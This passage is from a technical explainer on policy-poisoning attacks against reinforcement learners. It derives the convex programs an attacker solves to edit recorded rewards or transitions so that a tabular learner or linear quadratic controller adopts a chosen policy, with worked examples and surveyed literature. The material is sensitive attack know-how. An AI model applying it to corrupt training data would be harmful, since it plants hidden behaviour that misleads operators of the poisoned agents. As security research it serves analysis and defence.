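The choice of norm determines what kind of convex program the attacker has to solve. The ℓ1 norm contains absolute values, which are not linear. The standard way to remove them is to add an unknown $u_t$ for each record, require $-u_t\le r_t-r_t^0\le u_t$, and minimise the sum of the $u_t$. At the minimum, each $u_t$ equals the size of the corresponding change. The objective and all constraints are then linear, so this is a linear program. The ℓ∞ version is also a linear program, with a single bound $u$ shared by all records.

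For ℓ2, the attacker can minimise the sum of squared changes, since the same rewards minimise the sum and its square root. This is a convex quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It has a unique solution, whereas the linear programs can have many. Other values of $\alpha$ above 1 give problems that are convex but neither linear nor quadratic. Ma and colleagues solved their examples with CVXPY, a Python package that lets users write convex problems in nearly mathematical notation.

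### The two-state example, solved

In the two-state example, staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. Ma and colleagues chose "always move" as the target policy, with $\varepsilon=1$ and the ℓ2 norm. The solver swapped the rewards:

| State | Action | Original reward | Edited reward | Optimal Q-value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| A | move | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
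| B | move | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is 2. When Ma and colleagues ran the learner on the edited file, its Q-values converged, and the Q-value for moving was higher by exactly 1, the smallest margin the constraints permit.

This problem is small enough to prove by hand that no cheaper edit exists. Under the target policy the agent moves at every later step, so the two margin constraints are

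$$\hat R(\text{A, move})+0.9\,Q(\text{B, move})\;\ge\;\hat R(\text{A, stay})+0.9\,Q(\text{A, move})+1,$$

$$\hat R(\text{B, move})+0.9\,Q(\text{A, move})\;\ge\;\hat R(\text{B, stay})+0.9\,Q(\text{B, move})+1.$$

Adding them puts the same future values on both sides, and they cancel:

$$\hat R(\text{A, move})+\hat R(\text{B, move})-\hat R(\text{A, stay})-\hat R(\text{B, stay})\;\ge\;2.$$

In the original data the left-hand side is $0+0-1-1=-2$, so the attacker must raise it by at least 4. Changing a reward moves the left-hand side by at most the size of the change, so the sizes of the four changes must add up to at least 4. The largest is then at least 1, and the sum of their squares is at least 4. The attack therefore has an ℓ1 norm of at least 4, an ℓ∞ norm of at least 1 and an ℓ2 norm of at least 2. Swapping the rewards attains all three bounds at once, so they are the minimums.

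The same addition works for any margin. The changes must then total at least $2+2\varepsilon$, and the minimum ℓ2 cost is $1+\varepsilon$. This is twice the infimum of 1 when $\varepsilon=1$, and 1% more when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The excess of $\varepsilon$ is the largest the general bound allows for four records.

Larger problems have proofs like this too. By duality, the constraints of every feasible linear program with a finite minimum can be weighted so that their sum proves the minimum is correct. In the two-state example, both margin constraints have a weight of 1. Solvers usually return the weights with the solution, so a defender can check a claimed minimum without repeating the search. Convex quadratic programs have the same property.

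Swapping the rewards is the only optimal edit in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but there are others in the ℓ1 norm. For example, the attacker can leave the rewards for staying at 1 and raise both rewards for moving to 2. Moving is then worth 20 and staying 19, and the total change is again 4, with only two records edited. The attacker can also edit just one record, with a slightly larger total change, by raising the reward for moving out of A to about 4.22. The learner then moves in both states with the required margin.

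### A target that differs in one state

The norms agree on the swap because the example is symmetric. They give different answers if the target is to move in A and stay in B, so that the attacker has to reverse only the choice in A. Under this policy the agent ends up in B and collects the reward for staying there forever. Solving the linear Bellman equations turns the margin constraint in A into

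$$0.1\,\hat R(\text{A, move})+0.9\,\hat R(\text{B, stay})-\hat R(\text{A, stay})\;\ge\;\varepsilon.$$

With the original rewards the left-hand side is −0.1, so for $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker has to raise it by 1.1. The cheapest edits are as follows, and each also satisfies the constraint in B:

| Norm | Change to A, stay | Change to A, move | Change to B, stay | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
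| ℓ1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | −0.604 | +0.060 | +0.544 | 0.815 |
| ℓ∞ | −0.55 | +0.55 | +0.55 | 0.55 |

Lowering the reward for staying in A has the greatest effect per unit of change, so an attacker who minimises ℓ1 makes only that change. Under ℓ2 each change is proportional to its effect per unit, and under ℓ∞ all the useful changes are equally large. An attacker who wants to alter few records would choose ℓ1, and one who wants to avoid conspicuous values would choose ℓ∞. The attacker never changes the reward for moving out of B, because the agent does not take that action under the target policy and its choice in B is already correct by a wide enough margin.

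### The contrast with reward shaping

Engineers also edit rewards for a benign purpose, called reward shaping, in which they add bonuses to help an agent learn the original task faster. Careless bonuses can lead the agent to pursue them at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and adds

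$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, once discounting is taken into account. The bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. In each state, all actions' Q-values shift by the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same.

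Ma and colleagues applied shaping to the two-state example for comparison. They used the optimal value of each state, 10, as its potential, so every record received a bonus of $0.9\times10-10=-1$. Staying now earns 0 and moving earns −1. These are also the optimal Q-values, so staying is still better by 1. Value iteration reaches them in one round instead of approaching 10 and 9 gradually. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that using the value function as the potential always makes the shaped value function zero, and credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

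This shaping changes each of the four rewards by 1, as the attack does. The two edits are the same size in every norm, so a defender who measured only size could not tell them apart, but only the attack changes the policy.

The attacker can also add shaping to a working edit to bring the rewards closer to the originals, since shaping leaves every gap between actions unchanged. Adding 0.9 to every reward, which lowered the cost of the feasibility construction from 2.69 to 2, amounts to shaping with a potential of −9 in both states. The convex program includes all such adjustments, so the attacker doesn't have to look for them separately.

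Other reward changes preserve the optimal policy too, such as lowering the reward for an action the agent already avoids. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policy. An attacker who wants a different policy must make a change outside that set.

### Where the linear formulation comes from

The attack uses mathematics developed earlier for inverse optimisation, which seeks the smallest change to a problem that makes a chosen solution optimal. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, proved that for problems with linear costs, if an efficient algorithm can solve the original problem, an efficient algorithm can also find the smallest change in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. In policy poisoning, the recorded rewards correspond to the costs and the target policy to the chosen solution.

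Ng and Russell had already found the relevant constraints for decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, so they described all the reward functions under which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, the condition is

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

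Here $R$ is the vector of state rewards, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the transition matrices for following $\pi$ and for taking action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of every state under $\pi$. The inequality requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high after the policy's action as after any other action. As in the attack, fixing the policy makes the values linear in the rewards.

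Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities. Cevher notes in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero everywhere does. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy from its alternatives as clearly as possible, which gave them a linear program. Ma and colleagues instead fix a margin and minimise the change to the rewards.

Policy teaching moved from inferring an agent's rewards to changing them, using incentives to make the agent behave in a certain way. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a teacher who wants a student to form good study habits. If the teacher knows the student's rewards, a linear program finds the cheapest payments that induce a chosen policy, with a small margin $\varepsilon$ to rule out ties. The payments cannot be negative, and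 their expected discounted total must stay within a budget. Their cost therefore depends on how often the agent visits the states where payments are offered, while a poisoning attacker's objective counts every edited record equally.

Zhang and Parkes attached incentives to states rather than to state-action pairs, which makes some policies impossible to induce. In a world with two states, A and B, an agent strictly prefers to move from A only if B is worth more than A, and strictly prefers to move from B only if A is worth more than B, so no state-based reward can make "always move" the only optimal policy. Zhang and Parkes noted that "always stay" has the same problem, and that the problem disappears once rewards can differ between actions. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, also presented the linear program and extended their methods to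 targets that specify only part of a policy.

This approach works only if the target is fixed in advance. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes considered someone who wants to induce the agent to follow the most valuable policy possible within a limited budget. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The agent takes or leaves each item in turn, and the incentives needed to make it take an item equal the item's weight. Because the policy is now unknown, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which makes it non-convex.

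The bilevel formulation came from research on data poisoning. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) treated attacks on prediction systems as bilevel problems and replaced the learner's optimisation with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. These are equations and inequalities that identify the optimum when the learner's problem is convex and sufficiently regular. The attack on the tabular learner uses the simplest case of this method, setting the derivative of the squared error to zero.

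Mei and Zhu usually had to search for the best attack by gradient descent, but they found an exact solution for linear regression. Their example used the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000, which shows a downward trend. The attack that hides this trend with the smallest ℓ1 change to the data alters only one year's figure.

Zhu later worked with Ma on policy poisoning, which combines the bilevel approach with linear constraints of the kind used in policy teaching. Ma and colleagues don't cite the policy-teaching papers. Unlike the earlier programs, theirs starts from a file of records, so it accounts for how the learner averages the records and how many there are for each state-action pair.

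## Proof for linear control: a convex program that bounds the cost from above

Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) fitted to recorded data. The attack again leads to a convex program, but the program's minimum is only an upper bound on the minimum attack cost, and no attack can produce some target policies.

### The system and the two fits

The state $s_t$ is a vector of $n$ numbers and the action $a_t$ a vector of $m$ numbers. The system moves according to

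$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+w_t,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise. At each step the agent suffers the loss

$$L(s,a)=\tfrac12 s^\top Qs+q^\top s+\tfrac12 a^\top Ra+c,$$

and its reward is $-L(s,a)$. By the convention of control engineering, $Q$ and $R$ are now matrices that weight the state and the action, not Q-values and reward functions. The vector $q$ shifts the state at which the loss is lowest.

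The matrix $Q$ must be positive semidefinite ($Q\succeq0$), meaning that $v^\top Qv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. The matrix $R$ must be positive definite, meaning that $v^\top Rv>0$ for every nonzero $v$. If $Q$ and $R$ are single numbers, these conditions are $Q\ge0$ and $R>0$. They make large actions costly and prevent large states from lowering the cost without limit.

Ma and colleagues write the action term as $a^\top Ra$, but their formulas for the controller are correct only if the term is $\frac{1}{2}a^\top Ra$. For the term as written, every $R$ in those formulas should be $2R$. The slip does not affect convexity, because a linear equation stays linear when $R$ is replaced by $2R$.

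The learner knows none of the matrices. It estimates the dynamics by least squares:

$$(\hat A,\hat B)\in\arg\min_{A,B}\;\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|As_t+Ba_t-s_{t+1}\|_2^2.$$

A second least-squares fit gives the loss:

$$(\hat Q,\hat R,\hat q,\hat c)=\arg\min_{Q\succeq0,\;R\succeq\mu I,\;q,\;c}\;\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(\tfrac12 s_t^\top Qs_t+q^\top s_t+\tfrac12a_t^\top Ra_t+c+r_t\bigr)^2.$$

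The reward has a plus sign because loss and reward should add up to zero. The condition $R\succeq\mu I$, with a small fixed $\mu>0$, means that $R-\mu I$ is positive semidefinite. This lower bound on $R$ ensures that the permitted set includes its boundary and that a best fit exists. The attacker edits only rewards, so $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are constants that the attacker can compute from the original file.

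### The optimal controller

The learner next looks for the policy with the lowest expected discounted total loss on the fitted system. Suppose the lowest achievable total from state $s$ has the form $\tfrac12s^\top Xs+x^\top s+v$, for some matrix $X$, vector $x$ and number $v$. The best action then minimises the immediate loss plus $\gamma$ times this expression at the next state. Noise only adds a constant, so setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

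$$(\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B)\,a+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat A\,s+\gamma\hat B^\top x=0.$$

The solution is a linear rule, $a=Ks+k$, with

$$K=-\gamma(\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B)^{-1}\hat B^\top X\hat A,\qquad k=-\gamma(\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B)^{-1}\hat B^\top x.$$

Engineers call $K$ the gain. Substituting the rule back into the total loss and comparing terms gives the conditions that $X$ and $x$ must satisfy:

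$$X=\hat Q+\gamma\hat A^\top X(\hat A+\hat BK),$$

$$x=\hat q+\gamma(\hat A+\hat BK)^\top x.$$

Substituting the formula for $K$ into the first equation gives the algebraic Riccati equation, which takes the place of the Bellman equation here. Ma and colleagues assume that it has exactly one positive semidefinite solution. *Model-free stochastic linear quadratic design by semidefinite programming* (2024) gives conditions that ensure this. Some linear controller must be able to stabilise the system (stabilisability), and any part of the state that does not decay on its own must affect the loss (detectability).

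Since $\hat R$ is positive definite, exactly one action minimises the total loss, so the attacker needs no margin $\varepsilon$ to rule out ties.

### Why the exact attack is hard

The target policy is now a pair $(K^\dagger,k^\dagger)$. The attacker minimises $\|\mathbf r-\mathbf r^0\|_\alpha$ over the rewards $\mathbf r$, the fitted loss $(\hat Q,\hat R,\hat q,\hat c)$ and the unknowns $X$ and $x$. The constraints are that the formulas for $K$ and $k$ give the target, that $X$ and $x$ satisfy their equations with $X\succeq0$, and that $(\hat Q,\hat R,\hat q,\hat c)$ is the learner's fit to the edited rewards.

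The fit causes the difficulty. In the tabular case it was an average, which is linear in the rewards. Here it is itself a semidefinite program, a convex program in which some of the unknown matrices must be positive semidefinite, and it is part of the attacker's constraints.

A case with one unknown shows why this destroys convexity. Suppose the learner estimates a single number $R$, subject to $R\ge\mu$. Its estimate $\hat R$ is the larger of $\mu$ and the ordinary least-squares value, which is linear in the rewards. As with the Bellman equation, the maximum generally destroys convexity. The target policy let the attacker remove the maximum from the Bellman equation, but here the target does not determine whether $\hat R$ will equal $\mu$.

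### The surrogate problem

Ma and colleagues replaced the exact attack with a surrogate, a similar problem that is easier to solve. They removed the conditions $Q\succeq0$ and $R\succeq\mu I$ from the learner's fit, which reduced it to ordinary least squares, and added $\hat Q\succeq0$ and $\hat R\succeq\mu I$ to the attacker's constraints.

Every edit that the surrogate permits also works against the real learner. If the best of all fits satisfies the two conditions, it is also the best of the fits that satisfy them, so the real learner will choose it. However, the surrogate can exclude edits that would work, because the unconstrained fit may break the conditions even when the learner's constrained fit produces the target policy.

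Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference by minimising $(a+3)^2$ subject to $a\ge0$, which gives $a=0$. If the constraint is moved outside the minimisation, the minimiser is $a=-3$, which violates $a\ge0$, so the problem has no feasible solution.

Because the surrogate has a smaller permitted set,

$$\text{true minimum cost}\;\le\;\text{minimum cost of the surrogate}.$$

A solver is guaranteed to find a global optimum only for the right-hand side, so a lower-cost attack than the one it finds may exist. Likewise, the cost that Ma and colleagues report for a simulated vehicle may not be the lowest possible.

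### Proof that the surrogate is convex

The learner's fit no longer has constraints, so zero derivatives identify its solution. Write $e_t$ for the error on record $t$, the expression in brackets in the fit above. The conditions are

$$\sum_t e_t\,s_ts_t^\top=0,\qquad\sum_t e_t\,a_ta_t^\top=0,\qquad\sum_t e_t\,s_t=0,\qquad\sum_t e_t=0.$$

The states and actions are fixed data, and each $e_t$ is linear in $\hat Q$, $\hat R$, $\hat q$, $\hat c$ and $r_t$, so all of these equations are linear.

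The controller's formulas look worse, because they contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on two unknowns. However, the attacker knows what $K$ and $k$ must be. Multiplying both formulas by the matrix $\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B$ removes the inverse:

$$-\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat A=(\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B)K^\dagger,$$

$$-\gamma\hat B^\top x=(\hat R+\gamma\hat B^\top X\hat B)k^\dagger.$$

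In the equations for $X$ and $x$, the gain is now the constant $K^\dagger$, so no unknowns multiply each other, and all four equations are linear in $X$, $x$, $\hat Q$, $\hat R$ and $\hat q$. The remaining conditions, $\hat Q\succeq0$, $\hat R\succeq\mu I$ and $X\succeq0$, are convex because if $v^\top Mv$ and $v^\top Nv$ are both at least zero, so is any weighted average. The attack cost is a norm and therefore convex, which completes the proof.

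As in the tabular case, the attacker gets a convex problem by fixing the policy in advance. The proof also needs $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ to be constants. If the attacker falsifies the recorded states, $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ change too, and the constraints in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems* (King, Do and Chen, 2023) then multiply one unknown by another.

### A scalar example

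Take a system with one state variable and one action, $\hat A=\hat B=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, so that the next state is the current state plus the action. Suppose the attacker wants the gain $K^\dagger=-0.5$, which halves the state at every step. The first equation becomes

$$-0.9X=-0.5\,(R+0.9X),$$

which gives $X=1.111R$. The Riccati equation then gives

$$Q=X-0.9\times0.5\,X=0.55X=0.611R.$$

Both numbers are positive, so the target is feasible. The attacker has to edit the rewards so that the learner estimates a state weight 0.611 times the action weight.

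For a general gain, the same steps give $X=-KR/\bigl(0.9(1+K)\bigr)$ and $Q=(0.1-0.9K)X$:

| Gain $K$ | Next state without noise | $X$ | $Q$ | Can the attacker install it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5s$ | $-0.370R$ | $0.130R$ | No |
| 0 | $s$ | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| −0.5 | $0.5s$ | $1.111R$ | $0.611R$ | Yes |
| −0.9 | $0.1s$ | $10R$ | $9.1R$ | Yes |
| −1.5 | $-0.5s$ | $-3.333R$ | $-4.833R$ | No |

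A gain above 0 or below −1 would require a negative $X$, which would violate the constraints. A gain of exactly −1 would require $R=0$. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to −1, but only by making the state weight very large compared with the action weight.

These limits follow from the quadratic loss, which ignores signs and penalises every action. A gain of −1.5 overshoots zero and leaves the state half as large as before, with the opposite sign. A gain of −0.5 also halves the state, but with an action one third as large, so no permitted loss makes the larger action optimal. A positive gain adds to the loss and pushes the state further from zero, so doing nothing is better.

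A linear controller constrains the attacker more than the tabular learner does, because it fits a quadratic loss with $Q\succeq0$ and $R\succ0$ to whatever rewards it is given.

### How large the gap can be

A small example shows how much the surrogate can overstate the cost. Suppose the learner fits only $Q$ and $R$, with the floor at $\mu=0.18$, to two records from the scalar system. The first record has state $\sqrt2$ and action 0, so its predicted loss is $Q$. The second has state 0 and action $\sqrt2$, so its predicted loss is $R$. The recorded losses are 0.21 and −0.32, and the second is negative because of noise.

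The learner sets $\hat R$ to the floor, 0.18. To get a gain of −0.5, it has to estimate $\hat Q=0.611\times0.18=0.11$, so the attacker only needs to change the first reward by 0.1. This edit is infeasible in the surrogate because the unconstrained fit would have $R=-0.32$. The surrogate's smallest feasible edit also raises the second loss to 0.18, a change of 0.5. Its minimum is therefore 0.6 in the ℓ1 norm, six times the true minimum.

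The gap arises here because the learner's own floor produces part of the change the attacker wants. If the records are accurate and the loss they record is well inside the permitted set, there may be no gap, but Ma and colleagues do not prove a bound on its size.

Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation*, also avoided the inner fit, but by requiring the falsified losses to follow a permitted quadratic function exactly, so the learner recovers that function without error. They present the resulting convex program as an improvement on the surrogate because its solution is optimal, while the surrogate's may not be.

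That comparison is misleading about cost. An exactly quadratic set of losses gives zero error on every record, so it also satisfies the surrogate's constraints. With the same loss form and the same floor on $R$, Huang and Zhu's program permits only some of the edits that the surrogate permits, so its minimum cost can't be lower. If the original rewards are noisy, its cost includes removing the noise, even when the target is the policy the learner would have adopted anyway. Huang and Zhu argue that the restriction is useful because consistent data are harder to detect as false.

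### Which controllers an attacker can install

Ma and colleagues proved that the surrogate has a solution if the target $(K^\dagger,k^\dagger)$ is the optimal controller for the learner's estimated dynamics and some loss $L^\dagger$ with $Q^\dagger\succeq0$ and $R^\dagger\succeq\mu I$. Under this condition, a working edit exists, and some edit attains the minimum cost.

An edit exists because the attacker can set every reward to $r_t=-L^\dagger(s_t,a_t)$. The learner then recovers $L^\dagger$ exactly, and the controller follows from it. The published proof has a sign error: it sets $r_t=L^\dagger(s_t,a_t)$, which would make the learner recover the negative of the intended loss.

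The condition is also necessary, since a learner that adopts the target must have fitted a loss of this kind. The exact attack and the surrogate are therefore feasible for the same targets, although the surrogate may overstate the attack's cost.

The attacker can obtain the target by choosing a loss that expresses the desired behaviour and solving an ordinary control problem. The attacker has to solve it with $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ rather than the true dynamics, because the learner will use the estimates.

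The lower bound on $R$ does not rule out any targets. Multiplying $Q$, $R$ and $q$ by the same positive number leaves the optimal controller unchanged, so the attacker can scale up a loss whose $R$ is too small. This is also why $R$ was free in the scalar example. The solver picks the scale that requires the smallest change to the rewards.

The limits apply only to the gain $K$. Huang and Zhu proved that if no control is redundant, a feasible gain is feasible with every offset $k$. In the scalar system with a gain of −0.5, an attacker might want the state to settle at 3 instead of 0, which requires an offset of 1.5. Setting $q=-3Q=-1.833R$ achieves this by moving the minimum of the loss to a state of 3, and it leaves $Q$, $R$ and the gain unchanged.

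For systems with several variables, Huang and Zhu give necessary and sufficient conditions for a stabilising gain to be feasible. They assume that $A$ is invertible and that the controls can steer the system to any state. An attacker can use the conditions to check whether a target gain is feasible before solving the optimisation problem.

Huang and Zhu also write that a gain that fails to stabilise the system can't be optimal for any positive definite $Q$ and $R$. This holds only without discounting. With $A=1.05$, $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a gain of −0.04 is optimal when $Q$ is about $0.002R$, yet the state grows by 1% per step. The gain is still optimal because discounting shrinks future losses faster than they grow. Discounting can therefore allow an attacker to install a controller that fails to stabilise the system.

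The limits on the gain also depend on the form of loss the learner fits. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed for continuous-time systems that every linear feedback rule is optimal for some quadratic loss that includes a product of state and action. A simple example is $\tfrac12R(a-K^\dagger s)^2$, which is zero exactly when the agent follows the target rule. With this loss, a gain of −1.5 is optimal in the scalar system too. The learner that Ma and colleagues attacked has no product term in its loss, and adding one to make the model more flexible would remove these limits.

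### When the learner's fit is unique

The attacker must be able to predict which loss the learner will fit. If several losses fit the data equally well, the program may return one that gives the target while the learner returns another.

Ma and colleagues give a condition that prevents this. Build a matrix with one row per record, containing the products of pairs of state variables, the products of pairs of action variables, the state variables themselves and a 1. The fit is unique if this matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Since $Q$ and $R$ are symmetric, each product should appear only once, as in Huang and Zhu's version. The number of columns is then

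$$\frac{n(n+1)}2+\frac{m(m+1)}2+n+1.$$

With four state variables and two action variables there are 18 columns, so the learner needs at least 18 varied records. If a fixed rule $a=-0.5s$ generated all the data in a scalar system, $a^2$ would always be a quarter of $s^2$, and the learner couldn't separate the cost of acting from the cost of the state. Two action variables with $a_1^2+a_2^2=1$ in every record cause a similar problem, because their squares add up to the constant column. The condition involves only states and actions, so an attacker who edits rewards can't create or remove the problem.

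### Inverse optimal control

The attacker's central question is which losses make a given control law optimal. Control theorists had studied this question for decades under the name of inverse optimal control. Kalman (1964) posed it in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* and gave explicit conditions for linear systems with a quadratic loss and a single control variable.

Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, turned the problem into a convex one that allows several controls and an unknown $R$. In continuous time, where $As+Ba$ is the rate of change of the state, they look for $Q\succeq0$, $R\succ0$ and $P\succeq0$ that satisfy

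$$(A+BK)^\top P+P(A+BK)+K^\top RK+Q=0,\qquad B^\top P+RK=0.$$

The matrix $P$ corresponds to $X$. Because $K$ is known, the equations are linear in $P$, $Q$ and $R$, just as in the attack. The method requires a constant gain, but the optimal gain over a finite horizon changes with time. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) develops a different approach for that case.

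Continuous time also changes which gains can be optimal. If the action is the rate of change of a single state variable, so that $A=0$ and $B=1$, the equations give $P=-KR$ and $Q=K^2R$. Every negative gain is therefore optimal for some loss. The scalar example has a lower limit of −1 because a controller that acts in discrete steps can overshoot.

Inverse problems of this kind have many solutions. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes that proportional losses always give the same controller. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) removes this freedom by fixing the trace of $R$ in a convex program that also requires $Q\succeq0$ and a lower bound on $R$. The attacker doesn't need such a rule, because the fitted loss must match the edited rewards and the objective keeps those rewards close to the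 originals.

Boyd and colleagues include a further matrix inequality that guarantees detectability. Ma and colleagues leave it out, which can matter for an unstable system. For example, with $A=2$, $B=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $Q=0$, the Riccati equation has two permitted solutions, $X=0$ and $X=2.889R$. The second gives a gain of −1.444 and satisfies all the constraints on the controller, but the optimal action is always zero because the cost puts no weight on the state. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on which solution the learner's software returns. An attacker can avoid the problem by requiring $\hat Q$ to be at least a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, which guarantees detectability and keeps the program convex.

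## Which conditions make the attack convex, and what breaks them

The tabular learner and the linear controller fit different models, yet the attacks on both become convex programs for the same reasons. The two proofs by Ma and colleagues share six conditions:

- The edited data enter the learner's estimate linearly. The tabular learner averages the rewards, and the least-squares fit of the loss solves equations that are linear in them.
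- Data that the attacker leaves alone determine the rest of the model, which is $\hat P$ in the tabular case and $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ in the control case.
- The attacker wants one policy and has specified it completely.
- The set of outcomes that count as success includes its boundary.
- The cost is a convex function of the edit.
- The learner's own constraints, such as the floor on the matrix $R$, do not bind. The learner would fit the same model without them.

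Under these conditions, the record-by-record average of two successful edits also succeeds, for both learners. The boundary condition matters only for whether an optimal edit exists. Requiring the attacker to keep every reward between 0 and 1, or denying access to certain records, only adds linear constraints. These may raise the minimum of the attacker's objective or make the attack impossible, but the problem stays convex.

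The convex surrogate may overestimate the minimum cost when the learner's constraints bind, as they can for the linear controller. In several of the cases where another condition fails, a restricted version of the problem is still convex.

### Editing the transitions

Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change transition probabilities as well as rewards in the decision process that an agent plans with. They note that the results also apply to a learner that estimates the process from a batch of records. For each state-action pair, they multiply the change in the reward by $C_r$ and the change in the transition probabilities by $C_p$, then add the two. A norm combines these sums into the total attack cost.

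The margin is also defined differently, in that the target policy's score must exceed every other policy's by $\varepsilon$. A policy's score is its average reward per step or, with discounting, its expected discounted total reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With 100 states and two actions there are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ neighbours, or 100 in this example.

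The proof first shows that a target that beats all its neighbours is the only optimal policy. If another policy differs from the target in several states, then in at least one of them, switching to the target's action does not lower the score. Repeating this step leads to a neighbour of the target that scores at least as well as the original policy. The target beats that neighbour by $\varepsilon$, so it beats the original policy by at least $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that every policy visits every state.

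The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\rho^\pi=\sum_s\mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the share of time, discounted if necessary, that the agent spends in state $s$. If the attacker edits only rewards, these shares are constants and the constraints are linear. If the attacker also edits transitions, the shares become unknowns that must satisfy

$$\mu^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',\pi(s'))\,\mu^\pi(s'),$$

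where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Unknown probabilities now multiply unknown shares. The Bellman equation contains similar products.

An example shows how this breaks convexity. An agent can take a sure reward of 0.35 or take a two-stage trip whose stages succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The reward for the trip is 1 if both stages succeed and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the trip is worth 0.72, so the agent chooses it. An attacker who wants the agent to take the sure reward, with a margin of 0.05, must lower the product of the two probabilities to 0.3.

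| Edit | First stage | Second stage | Value of the trip | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the first probability | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.467 |
| Lower the second probability | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| Average of the two edits | 0.567 | 0.638 | 0.361 | 0.496 |

Both single edits succeed, but their average fails because it leaves the trip worth more than the sure reward. Each single edit is also a local optimum, since every successful edit close to it has a higher objective value. A local search that reaches the edit with value 0.525 will stop there, although the other edit's value is 11% lower.

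### When transitions alone are not enough

An attacker who can edit rewards can install any policy in a tabular learner, but one who can edit only transitions has less control. In the two-state example, an agent that always stays collects the maximum reward of 1 at every step wherever the transitions take it, so no change to the transitions can make it prefer to move in either state.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, covers the related case where all rewards are equal or nearly equal. A score is a weighted average of rewards, so two scores cannot differ by more than the gap between the highest and lowest reward. If that gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$, no transitions can produce the margin.

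The earlier paper also gives a condition that guarantees success for agents that maximise average reward. For every state $s$ and action $a$ where the target does not already have its margin, it requires

$$R(s,\pi^\dagger(s))-R(s,a)+B(s)-V_{\min}-\delta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})\;\ge\;\varepsilon\,(1+D).$$

Here $B(s)$ is the expected value of the next state after the target action, and $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest state values under the target policy. $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under that policy. The attacker must keep at least a fraction $\delta$ of every original transition probability, so that all states remain reachable.

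The proof constructs an attack that sends the agent to the lowest-valued state whenever it takes a wrong action. The condition ensures that this punishment outweighs any immediate reward from the wrong action. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may exist even when it fails.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a chain of four states in which the agent moves left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random state. The target policy is always to move right. Attacks on rewards succeeded at every margin they tried, but they report that attacks on transitions alone were infeasible for margins above 0.85 with average rewards, and above 0.75 with a discount factor of 0.99. Their search for transition attacks was approximate, so its failure does not prove that no attack exists.

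### Leaving the target actions alone

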